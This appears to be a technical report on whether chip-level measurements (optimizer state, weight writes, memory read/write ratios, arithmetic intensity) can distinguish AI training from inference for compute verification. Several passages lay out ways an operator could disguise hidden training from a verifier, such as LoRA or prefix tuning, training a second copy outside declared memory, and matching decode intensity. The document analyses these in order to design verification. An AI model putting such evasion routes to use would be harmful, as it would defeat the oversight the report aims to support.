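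For a 7-billion-weight model, weights and optimizer state together take an estimated 13.7 GB with SCALE and 40.4 GB with Adam, if every number takes two bytes. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. With a billion weights, SCALE reached a perplexity of 13.49, Muon 13.67 and a stabilised version of Adam 13.30. With 7 billion weights, SCALE reached 12.59 and Muon 12.72, with one run of each. *Gradient Multi-Normalization for Stateless and Scalable LLM Training* (2025) reports that another optimizer with no stored averages matched or beat Adam. These models are small by frontier standards, and SCALE's longest run used 100 billion tokens.

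Reinforcement learning may not need even these changes. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights using plain gradient descent. On maths tests with the longer answer limit, the largest Qwen model averaged 70.0% after this training and 69.5% after training with AdamW. The smallest averaged 56.8% with plain gradient descent and 58.2% with AdamW.

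Two measurements help explain why Adam's averages matter less in reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the latest gradient pointed almost exactly the same way as the running average, with a cosine of 0.997. In reinforcement learning the cosine was about zero, so the average held little useful information about the next step. The values of √v also varied about 22 times less between weights than in supervised fine-tuning, which left less variation for Adam to even out.

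The next table applies the usual memory budget to these methods. The figures for SCALE and plain gradient descent include the 32-bit weight copy here, and GaLore's rank is a quarter of the model's width.

| Method | Bytes per weight | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Muon | 12 | 840 GB |
| GaLore | 11 | 770 GB |
| SCALE or plain gradient descent | About 8 | 560 GB |
| FlashOptim's version of Adam | 7 | 490 GB |
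| Inference | 2 | 140 GB |

### LoRA and its limits

LoRA saves far more memory because it leaves the original weights alone. In place of each weight grid W, the model uses

W′ = W + γ × B × A

where γ is a fixed number. If W has *n* rows and *n* columns, B has *n* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *n* columns. The number *r* is called the rank. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before, and training then changes only A and B. With *n* at 8,192 and *r* at 16, they contain about 262,000 weights, compared with 67 million in W.

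Only the trained weights need gradients, high-precision copies and running averages. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights but needed only 37.7 million trained weights for LoRA fine-tuning. At 16 bytes each, the trained weights take 0.6 GB, compared with 350 GB for the original weights. For LoRA at rank 16 on a 70-billion-weight model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the total at 145 GB, only 5 GB more than the weights alone.

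Finding the small LoRA matrices in memory would not prove that training had taken place, because inference uses them too. Thinking Machines notes that one inference server can hold many sets of LoRA weights and use them for different customers in the same batch.

LoRA saves memory by restricting what training can change. Every row of B × A is a mixture of the same *r* rows of A, whereas full training can change each row of W independently. The restriction matters little if the task needs only a few kinds of change. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, who compared the two methods on a 7-billion-weight model. LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full training at learning from large amounts of new text and at following instructions. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instructions. To capture 90% of the variation in the changes made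 by full training, LoRA would have needed 10 to 100 times its typical rank.

Some of the measured gap may come from poor settings. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned noticeably worse when applied only to the attention layers, as in many earlier studies, than when applied to the feed-forward layers. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training. Raising the rank does not always help. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that training often uses far less rank than the adapter provides.

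The amount of training data sets a firmer limit on LoRA. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and put the information in training text at roughly 1 bit per token. At rank 256, LoRA adds 0.7 billion weights to an 8-billion-weight model, enough to store about 1.4 billion tokens by this estimate. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. The comparison is rough, because a model does not need to memorise its training text, but the gap is more than ten-thousandfold.

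Reinforcement learning gives a model far less information to store. Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt at a task provides about one bit, so the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided about 5.3 million bits. Rank-1 LoRA adds 3 million weights to an 8-billion-weight model, and those weights could store about 6 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results.

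LoRA also loses more quality than full training when batches are very large, and raising the rank does not remove this extra loss. This hurts an operator in a hurry, who would want large batches to keep many chips busy.

An operator could try to get around the rank limit by repeatedly adding B × A to W and starting again with new grids, because many small changes can add up to a complex one. Su and colleagues describe one such method, ReLoRA, which needed a period of full training first to match ordinary pretraining. Keeping the weights themselves in low-rank form works much worse. *GaLore* (2024) reports a perplexity of 142.5 for a billion-weight model built that way, compared with 15.6 for full training.

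### The smallest record that training needs

Whether training leaves the signature of Adam's two running averages depends on the choice of optimizer. Muon works at frontier scale with one running average, and SCALE works in smaller models with almost none. Gradients are harder to avoid with backpropagation, but the chip does not have to hold them all at once. It can update each layer as soon as that layer's gradient is ready, then discard the gradient. For the 80-layer, 70-billion-weight model, this reduces gradient storage from 140 GB to about 1.75 GB across the system. It also reduces the memory needed for FlashOptim's version of Adam from 7 bytes per weight to 5.

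The operator can then no longer use gradient accumulation and must process the whole batch at once. With 4 million tokens on 1,024 chips, each chip would handle about 3,900 tokens. Storing their activations would take about 87 GB per chip, more than an H100 can hold, but full recomputation would reduce this to about 6 GB. Another option is to use one buffer for both gradients and optimizer state. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues describe a version of Muon that accumulates gradients directly in its running average.

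A precise record of small changes seems closer to necessary. Even *Puro-2B* (2026), a training recipe that does much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, accumulates gradients and optimizer state in 32 bits. In *ECO*, Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues (2026) tried training without a precise copy of the weights. When they stored the weights only in 8 bits and rounded to the nearest value, training failed at every model size they tested, from 30 million to 800 million weights.

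Random rounding worked better because it preserves small changes on average. A change of a tenth of the distance to the next value moves the weight to that value one time in ten. But the 800-million-weight model trained this way finished with a loss of 2.95, compared with 2.53 for standard training. A 200-million-weight model trained the standard way reached a lower loss, 2.82, with about a sixteenth of the computation.

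ECO also uses random rounding, but it adds the rounding error to Adam's average of the gradient so that later updates can correct for it. This lowered the loss to 2.54 and cut memory from 12 to 9 bytes per weight, not counting gradients. ECO still keeps a record of small changes, but stores it in the same space as the average. An operator could not simply combine ECO with SCALE, which keeps no such average for most layers.

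The record can still be very small on each chip. FlashOptim's 8-bit correction adds one byte per weight, or 70 GB for a 70-billion-weight model. That is about 68 MB per chip when spread over 1,024 chips.

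## Weight writes and the balance of memory reads and writes

An operator can shrink almost everything that training keeps in memory, but it still has to write the changed weights somewhere. Ordinary inference never changes the weights, so weight writes are the strongest candidate for a necessary signature of training. Detecting training this way is hard because weight writes take up less than 1% of the time in a typical large run, and permitted work also writes weights.

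### The traffic of one update

Some experimental chips do arithmetic inside the memory cells that hold the weights. *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the forward and backward passes on these chips leave the weights in place, and only the weight update rewrites them.

On a GPU, the update moves the optimizer state as well. For each weight, standard Adam reads the 16-bit gradient, the 32-bit copy of the weight and the two running averages, a total of 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes. It then writes another 14 bytes: the 32-bit copy, both averages and a new 16-bit weight. For 70 billion weights, it reads 980 GB and writes 980 GB. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with faster memory, can move 4.8 TB per second, so 64 of them sharing the work would need about 6.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are mostly idle during that time, which probably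 explains the dip in current that Gargiulo and Kulp searched for.

Suppose a company trains this model on 6,400 H200s, split into 100 groups of 64 that each hold a complete copy of it. If the chips run at 40% of their rated speed, a batch of 10 million tokens takes about 1.6 seconds, so the update takes up about 0.4% of that time.

An efficient program updates the weights in a single operation. For each weight, it reads four numbers and writes three, according to *Chronicals* (2026), which is 28 bytes if each number takes four bytes. Less efficient software splits the update into several operations and moves more data. In an example from *NOVAK* (2026), such an update moved 1.02 GB for 25.6 million weights, or about 40 bytes per weight.

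An operator can reduce this memory traffic further. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a version of Adam that keeps the weights, gradients and averages in 16 bits, so an update reads only 8 bytes and writes 6 per weight. The averages and precise copies of the weights can also stay in CPU memory, as *TRANSIT* (2026) describes. If the CPU does the update too, the GPU's memory only has to supply a gradient and receive a new 16-bit value for each weight. That still leaves 140 GB to write at every update, though LoRA cuts the amount much further.

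A program can also update each layer right after that layer's backward pass, as *GreedySnake* (2025) describes, instead of updating all the layers in a separate phase. In an 80-layer model, this splits the 6.4-millisecond burst into 80 bursts of 0.08 milliseconds, spread through the backward pass.

### Reads and writes in other work

A decode step for the same model reads all 140 GB of weights. With 64 users, it writes 64 cache entries of 0.33 MB each, or 21 MB in total, so the chips read about 6,700 bytes for every byte they write. Reading the users' existing caches raises the ratio further. *Managed-Retention Memory* (Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2025) also gives a ratio of over 1,000 to 1 for decode.

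These figures leave out the intermediate results that a chip soon discards. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, found that writing them to memory would multiply a decode step's write traffic by up to 100. The ratio in the example would then fall to about 67. GPUs keep some of these results in a small, fast on-chip cache instead. When Niu and colleagues measured decode, reads matched the size of the weights and key-value caches to within about 0.2% on average. Writes exceeded the size of the new key-value cache entries, and the researchers did not model the excess. A verifier could therefore predict a server's reads from its declared work much more accurately than its writes.

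Prefill writes far more to memory than decode does. Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry*, measured a 7-billion-weight model on a desktop chip. Decode read 13.47 GiB per token and wrote almost nothing. Prefill of a 1,510-token prompt read 38.2 GiB and wrote 7.9 GiB, a read-to-write ratio of less than 5 to 1. New key-value entries account for only about 0.2 GiB of those writes, so nearly all the rest must have been intermediate results.

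Prefill writes about 5.6 MB per token. Training would store about 4.5 MB of activations per token for a model of this shape, by Korthikanti and colleagues' count. Prefill may therefore already write about as much as training would store, without keeping it, although *Kitsune* (2025) describes storing activations as what training adds to an ordinary forward pass. The comparison is rough because the counters record traffic at the chip's cache and may count data that the chip overwrites before it reaches memory.

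The backward pass adds both reads and writes, so the ratio between them may change little. *Pagoda* (2025) estimates that training moves about three times as much data as inference in image-recognition networks, but leaves open whether this holds for transformers. Inci, Isgenc and Marculescu (2022), in *Efficient Deep Learning Using Non-Volatile Memory Technology*, measured read-to-write ratios from 2 to 26 in a GPU's cache, across image-recognition networks and a scientific benchmark. As batches grew, the ratio rose in training and fell in inference. On that evidence, an operator could bring the training and inference ratios closer together just by choosing batch sizes.

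| Work | Read | Written | Bytes read per byte written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam update, 70 billion weights | 980 GB | 980 GB | 1 |
| Copying data within GPU memory (measured) | 4 GiB | 4 GiB | 1 |
| Prefill of 1,510 tokens, 7 billion weights (measured) | 38.2 GiB | 7.9 GiB | 4.8 |
| Decode for 64 users, 70 billion weights, at most 100 times the cache writes | 140 GB | 2.1 GB | 67 |
| The same, counting only new cache entries | 140 GB | 21 MB | 6,700 |

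Training is easy to distinguish from decode by its balance of memory reads and writes, but not from prefill. The weight update has a distinctive ratio of reads to writes, but any large copy within memory has the same ratio. A measurement averaged over a second would mix the 6-millisecond update with a much longer forward and backward pass.

### What rarer updates cost

Gradient accumulation lets an operator update the weights less often by adding up the gradients of several small batches before each update. This does not slow the processing of tokens, but the model learns less per token once the batch is large.

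Tao and colleagues set out the standard model of this effect, which McCandlish and colleagues published in 2018. Let G be the true gradient, H the curvature of the loss, and Σ the variation between the gradients of single examples. A step of size η along the gradient of a batch of size B changes the expected loss by

−η|G|² + ½η² × [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

The first term is the progress. The second is the harm from overshooting, and it includes noise that shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of η, the progress from one update, as a share of what a perfectly accurate gradient would give, is

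h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG. A batch equal to B_noise makes half the maximum progress. The number of updates a run needs is proportional to 1/h(B), and the number of tokens is proportional to B + B_noise.

A formula in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a critical batch size of about 30 million tokens for a run of 10 trillion tokens. Batches larger than the critical size become wasteful. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the paper used the formula for runs of at most 152 billion tokens. The table uses 30 million as B_noise for the company with 6,400 H200s.

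| Tokens per update | Progress per update, h(B) | Updates needed | Time between updates | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 25% | 1,000,000 | 1.6 seconds | 19 days |
| 30 million | 50% | 500,000 | 4.9 seconds | 28 days |
| 100 million | 77% | 325,000 | 16 seconds | 62 days |
| 300 million | 91% | 275,000 | 49 seconds | 157 days |
| 1 billion | 97% | 257,500 | 2.7 minutes | 489 days |

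Tripling the batch halves the number of updates and makes the run 50% longer. Larger batches keep lengthening the run but remove fewer and fewer updates, and no batch size can bring the number below 250,000. With a billion tokens per update, the weights stay unchanged for nearly three minutes at a time, but the run takes 26 times as long.

That floor helps a verifier that checks at random moments. The expected number of checks that land on an update depends on the total time the run spends updating, which is about 1.8 hours in the first row and 27 minutes in the last. The operator can therefore reduce that number by a factor of four at most. Even in the first row, only about one check in 250 would land on an update, so the verifier would need to monitor continuously or make a very large number of checks.

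The value of B_noise is uncertain. Tao and colleagues warn that the common shortcut of leaving out the curvature can underestimate the measured critical batch size by orders of magnitude. The batch-size limit also depends on how it is defined. *OpenGNS* (2026) sets it where the overhead passes 20%, whereas a batch equal to B_noise needs twice the minimum number of tokens. That study also found that the noise depends mainly on the loss a model has reached and hardly at all on the model's size.

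Honest operators also have reasons to update weights less often. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, measured the critical batch size directly and found that it changes during training. The researchers therefore started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. A model with a billion weights reached a slightly better loss than in its original run, with 43% fewer updates. However, Kimpson and colleagues found in their facility study that much larger or very uneven batches make training less efficient.

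Gradient accumulation makes writes to the weights rarer, but it also leaves a trace, because the chips still write data as large as the weights after each small batch. They add the new gradients to a running total, which *GreedySnake* describes as stored in full precision. At four bytes per weight, each copy of a 70-billion-weight model reads and writes 280 GB for every small batch. Fewer, larger batches would reduce this traffic but need more memory for activations.

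### Permitted work that also changes weights

Loading a model writes all of its weights to memory. When a company replaces a model on a server, the server finishes its current requests and then overwrites the old weights. Legtchenko and colleagues say replacements are usually hours or more apart, but they also planned for a future in which servers replace models once a second, so a verifier cannot safely assume that permitted loading will stay rare.

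The way data is written to GPU memory can help distinguish loading a model from updating its weights. GPUs have separate units for copying data, called copy engines, and Panigrahy and colleagues could distinguish their traffic from the writes of ordinary programs. Once the server had loaded its model, the copy engines moved nothing while it answered a request. A normal load would probably appear as copy-engine traffic, and a normal update as program writes. An operator could make an update look more like a load by running it on the CPU and copying the results to the GPU. Permitted copies can also look like program writes, because Nvidia's software uses an ordinary program to copy data within GPU memory.

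**Adapter swapping** writes much less. A server may swap LoRA weights whenever a different customer needs them. At rank 16, a set for the 70-billion-weight model takes roughly 0.5 GB, while one training update to the same set writes about 3.8 GB, including its optimizer state. A server could easily match that amount by swapping several sets in a row. The content of the writes would distinguish swapping from training better than the amount, because a swap loads existing weights that the operator could have declared, while training produces weights that match no earlier record. A verifier could check this with a fingerprint of each set, a short code that changes if any weight changes.

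**Weight transfers in reinforcement learning** would fail such a check, so they are useful evidence about machines that only generate answers. Each transfer writes 140 GB to every copy of the 70-billion-weight model. If a round of generation lasts 15 to 20 minutes, as in *SortedRL*'s example, the traffic would look like that of a server that changes models a few times an hour, and the fingerprints of those models would not match any declared model.

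An operator could send only an adapter instead. The rank-1 adapter that Thinking Machines considered for an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million weights, or 6 MB at two bytes each. That is about as much data as the key-value cache holds for 18 tokens in the 80-layer example. No measurement of total writes would reveal an update this small, so the verifier would have to know which part of memory held the adapter.

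**Learning at inference time** raises a harder problem, because it blurs what counts as a weight. Some models replace part of the key-value cache with a grid of numbers S, which the chip rewrites for every token. In one common design, known as the delta rule, the rewriting follows

new S = S − β × (Sk − v) × kᵀ

where k and v are the token's key and value and β is a step size. This is a step of gradient descent that makes S better at predicting v from k. The arithmetic is therefore a small piece of training, although its purpose is to remember a single conversation.

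It also changes the balance of reads and writes. Suppose a model has 60 such layers, each with 64 grids of 128 by 128 two-byte numbers, so that each user's grids take 126 MB. With 64 users, a decode step would read about 8 GB of grids and write the same amount. If the model also had 140 GB of weights, the chips would read only about 18 bytes for every byte they wrote, compared with thousands in ordinary decode.

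Prefix tuning, an established alternative to LoRA, helps an evader because it leaves the original weights fixed. Training instead adjusts a set of keys and values that the model reads before every prompt, and these occupy memory in the same form as the cache of a long system prompt. A rule that mentioned only weights would not cover prefix tuning. A better rule might cover any learned numbers that the operator keeps after a request ends and applies to other requests, though it would also catch some harmless stored caches.

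### Finding the weights in memory

Total memory traffic cannot show whether a write changed a weight, a gradient or a cache entry. The counters that Panigrahy and colleagues used record which type of unit made a request but not the memory address. They also add up the traffic from every program running on the GPU, so one program's writes can mask another's.

Seeing the addresses would not be enough either, because any address can hold any kind of data. A similar problem arises in *HBFSim* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a GPU with two kinds of memory. A program's instructions do not show which kind of memory an address belongs to, so *HBFSim* requires each program to register the address ranges in advance. An access that falls only partly inside a registered range causes an error instead of being treated as ordinary traffic. A verifier could similarly require the operator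 to declare where the weights are, and the chip would record or refuse any write to that range.

Slides from Stanford describe a way to enforce such a boundary for memory that wears out when rewritten. The operating system admits only data that programs mostly read, and every write into this memory must go through one controlled path. If a program tries to change the data directly, the system first moves the data to ordinary memory and makes the change there. This would protect the declared weights but not prevent training, because the program could train the copy in ordinary memory.

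An operator could exploit the same gap by leaving the declared weights untouched and training a second copy elsewhere. To detect this, the verifier would need to check that the protected model is the one answering requests and that nothing else in memory is being trained. Recomputing a sample of answers could help with the first check. Measuring read traffic might help with the second, because training a second copy adds reads that the declared work does not explain, but the verifier would need to know the true number of users and the length of their conversations.

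### Memory that resists rewriting

Hardware designers have a commercial reason to treat weights differently from other data. Today's accelerator memory supports both reads and writes, but inference servers make little use of its ability to write. According to a talk cited by Hu and colleagues, about 93% of a trillion-parameter model's bytes are read-only. Hu and colleagues themselves estimated that read-only data makes up 40% to 50% of all memory traffic for Kimi K3 with a million-token context. Memory that can't be written quickly or often could be cheaper or hold more, and it might also make training harder.

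High-bandwidth flash is the closest to market. It stacks flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, next to the processor. Sandisk and SK hynix introduced a specification in August 2026, and Hu and colleagues expect the first samples for inference to reach customers in 2027. According to *SlipStream* (2026), a flash cell lasts for 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites, and flash has 100 to 1,000 times less write bandwidth than current accelerator memory. The SlipStream design keeps only weights in flash.

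These limits would obstruct training less than they seem to. One of Son and colleagues' simulated GPUs has seven stacks of flash and one 36 GB stack of ordinary high-bandwidth memory. In the earlier example, each of the 64 chips in a group needs only 17.5 GB for its share of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. An operator could keep all of that in the ordinary stack instead of writing it to the flash.

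Another of their designs uses only flash, with 4,096 GB per GPU and a write speed of 128 GB per second. Each chip's 15.3 GB share of an update would take 0.12 seconds to write, and storing all the activations would take another 0.27 seconds. Together, these writes would lengthen a 1.6-second training step by roughly a quarter, not counting other intermediate results. The update writes wouldn't wear out the flash quickly if the system spread them evenly, because a million updates would rewrite each cell about 3,700 times.

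Inference can also wear out flash that holds the key-value cache. Son and colleagues found that in most of their scenarios the cells would need to survive far more than 100,000 rewrites over three years. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) concludes that flash is unsuitable for caches that change with every token. *FlashAccel* (2026) is more optimistic. Its simulated GPUs write at most 988 MB of cache per second, and it assumes that cells could last ten times longer if they held data only briefly. If manufacturers improve flash enough to hold caches, they will also make it better for training.

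The same trade-off applies to the memory that Legtchenko and colleagues propose, which would hold data for hours or days instead of years. Memory built to have its model replaced every hour for five years would survive about 44,000 rewrites per cell. A training run that filled this memory and updated it every 1.6 seconds would use up those rewrites in about 20 hours. But memory built for their more demanding case, a replacement every second, would survive 158 million rewrites and put no practical limit on training.

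Permanently fixed weights would be a much stronger barrier. *BitROM* (2025) is a research design that stores a model's weights in read-only memory on the chip and keeps only the growing key-value cache in writable memory. An operator could not retrain those weights, but might still train an adapter if the chip had somewhere to store one and could add its output to the model's. The drawback for honest users is that changing the model requires making a new chip.

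*Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) proposes sending the weights to the accelerators through optical fibre, while local memory holds only activations and caches. In its example, a 70-billion-weight model needs 140 GB of weights for each token but less than 1.4 GB of other data. A verifier could in principle check the weights as they passed through the fibre, instead of having to find them in a chip's memory. The accelerators' local memory would still have to be too small to hold a second model, because otherwise an operator could train one there.

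## Arithmetic intensity and where it fails to separate training from inference

Training does hundreds or thousands of arithmetic operations for every byte it moves to or from a chip's memory, while decode usually does fewer than a hundred. A verifier that could measure this ratio, called arithmetic intensity, could tell training from decode. Scher and Thiergart listed a similar measurement, how much of its memory bandwidth a chip uses, among several speculative ways to distinguish training from inference. But prefill has about the same arithmetic intensity as training.

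### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates the highest speed at which a chip can run a computation:

speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic speed and (intensity × memory bandwidth)

At low intensity, the arithmetic units wait for data, so doubling the intensity doubles the speed. At high intensity, the arithmetic units are always busy and memory no longer matters. The crossover lies at the peak speed divided by the bandwidth. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, the earlier figure of about 300 is more precisely

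989 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 operations per byte

*All About Rooflines*, another chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, notes that H100s usually reach only 80% to 85% of their rated arithmetic speed. In *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth on a 94-gigabyte version of the H100 and put its crossover at 316 operations per byte. Their H200 had almost the same arithmetic speed but nearly twice the bandwidth, so its crossover was only 163. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes how the crossover had risen from the A100 to the H100. A verifier would therefore need a separate crossover figure for each type of chip.

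### Where each kind of work falls

Take again a layer with *a* inputs and *b* outputs that processes *m* tokens together, so that the forward product takes 2*mab* operations. The chip reads the inputs (*ma* numbers) and the weights (*ab*), then writes the outputs (*mb*). At two bytes per number, the intensity is

2*mab* / 2(*ma* + *ab* + *mb*) = *mab* / (*ma* + *ab* + *mb*)

If *m* is much smaller than *a* and *b*, the weights account for nearly all the traffic and the intensity is about *m*. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, 64 tokens give an intensity of 63, and about 320 tokens reach the H100's crossover.

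Each of the two gradient products in the backward pass also reads grids of two of these three sizes and writes a grid of the third, so it has the same arithmetic intensity as the forward product.

**Training** gives each chip far more tokens than it needs to pass the crossover. In an example from *All About Rooflines*, 128 GPUs share 512 texts of 4,096 tokens, or about 16,000 tokens per GPU, which gives an intensity of about 3,300 in the 8,192-wide layer. Even a microbatch of 450 tokens would give about 400.

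**Prefill** follows the same formula, with *m* as the prompt length. A 16,000-token prompt therefore has the same intensity in this layer as the training example. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) adds that prefill's intensity rises further in very long prompts, as comparisons between tokens come to dominate the arithmetic.

**Decode** processes one token per user in each step, so *m* is the number of users and the intensity is about equal to the batch size. Key-value caches lower the intensity because each user's cache must be read separately, while the weights are read once for the whole batch.

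For the 80-layer, 70-billion-weight model used in earlier examples, the cache takes about 330,000 bytes per token. Attention does about 8 operations for each of those bytes, because eight heads share each set of keys and values. With *B* users who each have *s* earlier tokens, the intensity of a decode step is about

*B* × (1.4×10^11 + 2.6×10^6 × *s*) / (1.4×10^11 + *B* × 3.3×10^5 × *s*)

If 64 users each have a 10,000-token conversation, this gives an arithmetic intensity of about 30 instead of 64. At that length, adding more users could not raise the intensity above about 51. Once conversations exceed roughly 1,500 tokens, decode cannot reach the H100's crossover at any batch size. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) found a similar ceiling for two small models, a factor of 5 to 22 below the crossovers of the GPUs it considered.

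Measurements support this account, except that Ma, Afzal and colleagues found an intensity of about 10 instead of 1 with a single user. This is because the chip multiplies numbers in blocks of fixed size, and its counters include the padding that fills a block when there is only one token. With a 4-billion-weight model, ordinary decode stayed far below the crossovers of both the H100 and the H200 at every batch size up to 64.

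**The optimizer update** is the one part of training with low arithmetic intensity. Adam does roughly a dozen operations per weight and moves 28 bytes, so its intensity is below 0.5 operations per byte, lower even than decode's. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect memory bandwidth to limit the update. But it barely changes the average intensity of a training step. In the earlier example of a company with 6,400 H200s, each group of 64 chips does about 4.2×10^16 operations per step, while its update moves only about 2 terabytes.

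### A test of 286 set-ups

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether intensity alone could identify training by comparing 286 non-training set-ups with the range they had measured for training. The set-ups covered six kinds of work, all on an H100 NVL, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the training range.

| Kind of work | Set-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill with GPT-2 language models | 115 | Matched training almost exactly in 32-bit arithmetic |
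| Image recognition with convolutional networks (ResNet) | 95 | Entered the training range as batches grew |
| Decode with GPT-2 language models | 30 | Stayed limited by memory |
| Image recognition with transformers | 19 | Entered the range with a single image |
| Models using different number formats | 18 | Overlapped the range, but the format shifted the intensity |
| Forward pass of ResNet training, without the backward pass or update | 9 | Closest to training in the work it does |

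The overall share of 35.3% is a poor guide to how many false alarms a data centre would produce, because it depends on the mix of set-ups the researchers chose. More decode in the test would have lowered the share, and more prefill would probably have raised it.

The language models were also small and old, and the training range came from 32-bit arithmetic, whereas large runs mostly use 16-bit. 32-bit numbers lower the intensity because the same operations move twice as many bytes. Training and prefill would probably still overlap if both used 16-bit numbers, because the matrix products in both follow the same formula. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a verifier also needs to look at how a chip's activity changes over time.

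### Inference that moves towards training

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike. Operators have already adopted several developments in inference that raise its arithmetic intensity, because they make it faster or cheaper.

The simplest is to serve more users at once, though long conversations limit how far this can go. DaoCloud's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a system of 24 Nvidia B300 chips that handled about 700 requests at a time with 8,000-token prompts, but only about 25 with 256,000-token prompts. The model, GLM-5.2, is a mixture of experts that uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights, or about a nineteenth, for each token. With large batches, the chips still have to read nearly all the weights. With two-byte weights, such a model would need about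 5,500 tokens per step, instead of 295, to reach the H100's crossover.

Newer attention designs raise the arithmetic intensity of decode. DeepSeek-V2 stores one compressed record of 576 numbers per token in each layer, and all 128 of its attention heads share it. Based on the dimensions Singh gives, its attention does about 240 operations per byte of cache, compared with 8 in the 80-layer example. That is above the crossover Ma, Afzal and colleagues measured for the H200, so long conversations would no longer keep decode far below the crossover.

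**Speculative decoding** also raises the intensity of decode. A small, fast program called a drafter predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Each read of the weights then processes several tokens per user, which makes decode resemble a series of very short prefills.

In tests by Ma, Afzal and colleagues, a 4-billion-weight model checking 16 tokens per user reached the H100's crossover with 32 users and the H200's with 16. When it checked 7 tokens per user, it stayed below the H100's crossover at every batch size tested but passed the H200's at 32 users. The conversations were short, at about 260 tokens, and longer ones would lower the arithmetic intensity.

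Operators have a reason not to go far past the crossover. The main model accepted fewer than 3 of the 16 tokens it checked, and beyond the crossover, checking the rejected ones added computing time. On each chip, speculative decoding stopped saving energy within about a doubling of the batch size at which the chip reached its crossover. A company that sells fast replies might accept the extra computation, because adding users to a batch doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

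Running prefill on separate machines creates a bigger problem for a verifier. A machine that does both phases often mixes pieces of prompts into its decode batches, and its average intensity depends on the mix. A machine that does only prefill has high intensity whenever it is working. In DaoCloud's system, 16 of the 24 chips do only prefill and the other 8 do only decode, so by this measure two-thirds of the chips would look as if they were training.

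It is unclear how common such systems are. Hao AI Lab (2025), which helped develop the approach, reported that almost every production-grade program for serving language models supported it. Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Buzz* that large-scale use was still limited because the systems are complicated to optimise. A PyTorch engineering post describes Meta's work to run prefill and decode on separate machines at large scale for its own language model products.

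**Diffusion language models** can avoid ordinary decode. They start with a stretch of masked tokens and fill it in over several passes, each processing every position at once. Without a cache, each pass also reprocesses the prompt. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper et al., 2025) compares these passes to prefill and finds that arithmetic usually limits their speed, except when the text is short.

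*CDLM* (2025) calculated the intensity of several designs for a 512-token prompt and a 256-token answer:

| Way of generating text | One user | 128 users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decode | 1.0 | 71 |
| Diffusion over the whole text | 439 | 1,040 |

A compromise is to generate text in blocks and cache the finished ones. With blocks of 32 tokens, the intensity was 31 for one user and passed the A100's crossover at about 8 users.

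Diffusion still had drawbacks in these 2025 studies. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary models produced more tokens per second when serving many users at once. On one coding test, *CDLM*'s faster version of a diffusion model scored 53.0%, against 81.7% for an ordinary model of similar size. If operators did switch to diffusion, they would stop running the one kind of inference that an intensity test identifies well.

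### The price of matching decode

Arithmetic intensity can identify decode, but not inference in general. It could still be useful on chips that the operator has declared for decode only, because the roofline model gives a minimum slowdown for any training hidden there. An H100 can move at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so at an average intensity of I operations per byte, it can do at most I × 3.35 trillion operations per second. This limit holds whether the operator lowers the average with tiny batches, needless memory traffic or real decode mixed in between training steps.

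Training at 40% of an H100's rated speed takes about 396 trillion operations per second. Even at full memory bandwidth, that requires an intensity of about 118 operations per byte. The table shows how much slower training would have to run to match the intensity of various kinds of decode.

| Decode to be matched | Intensity | Minimum slowdown of training |
|---|---|---|
| One user, as measured with padding | 10 | 12 times |
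| 64 users with 10,000-token conversations | 30 | 3.9 times |
| 64 users, ignoring caches | 64 | 1.8 times |
| 32 users, checking four tokens each, ignoring caches | 128 | None |

The first two slowdowns in the table are larger than any caused by the disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the worst of which slowed training by a factor of about 3.3. Actual slowdowns would probably be larger than the table shows, because few programs can use all of a chip's memory bandwidth while also doing useful arithmetic. But speculative decoding can remove the minimum slowdown, even with batches of ordinary size. The verifier would need to know how many tokens the operator checks at once, as well as the number of users and the length of their conversations.

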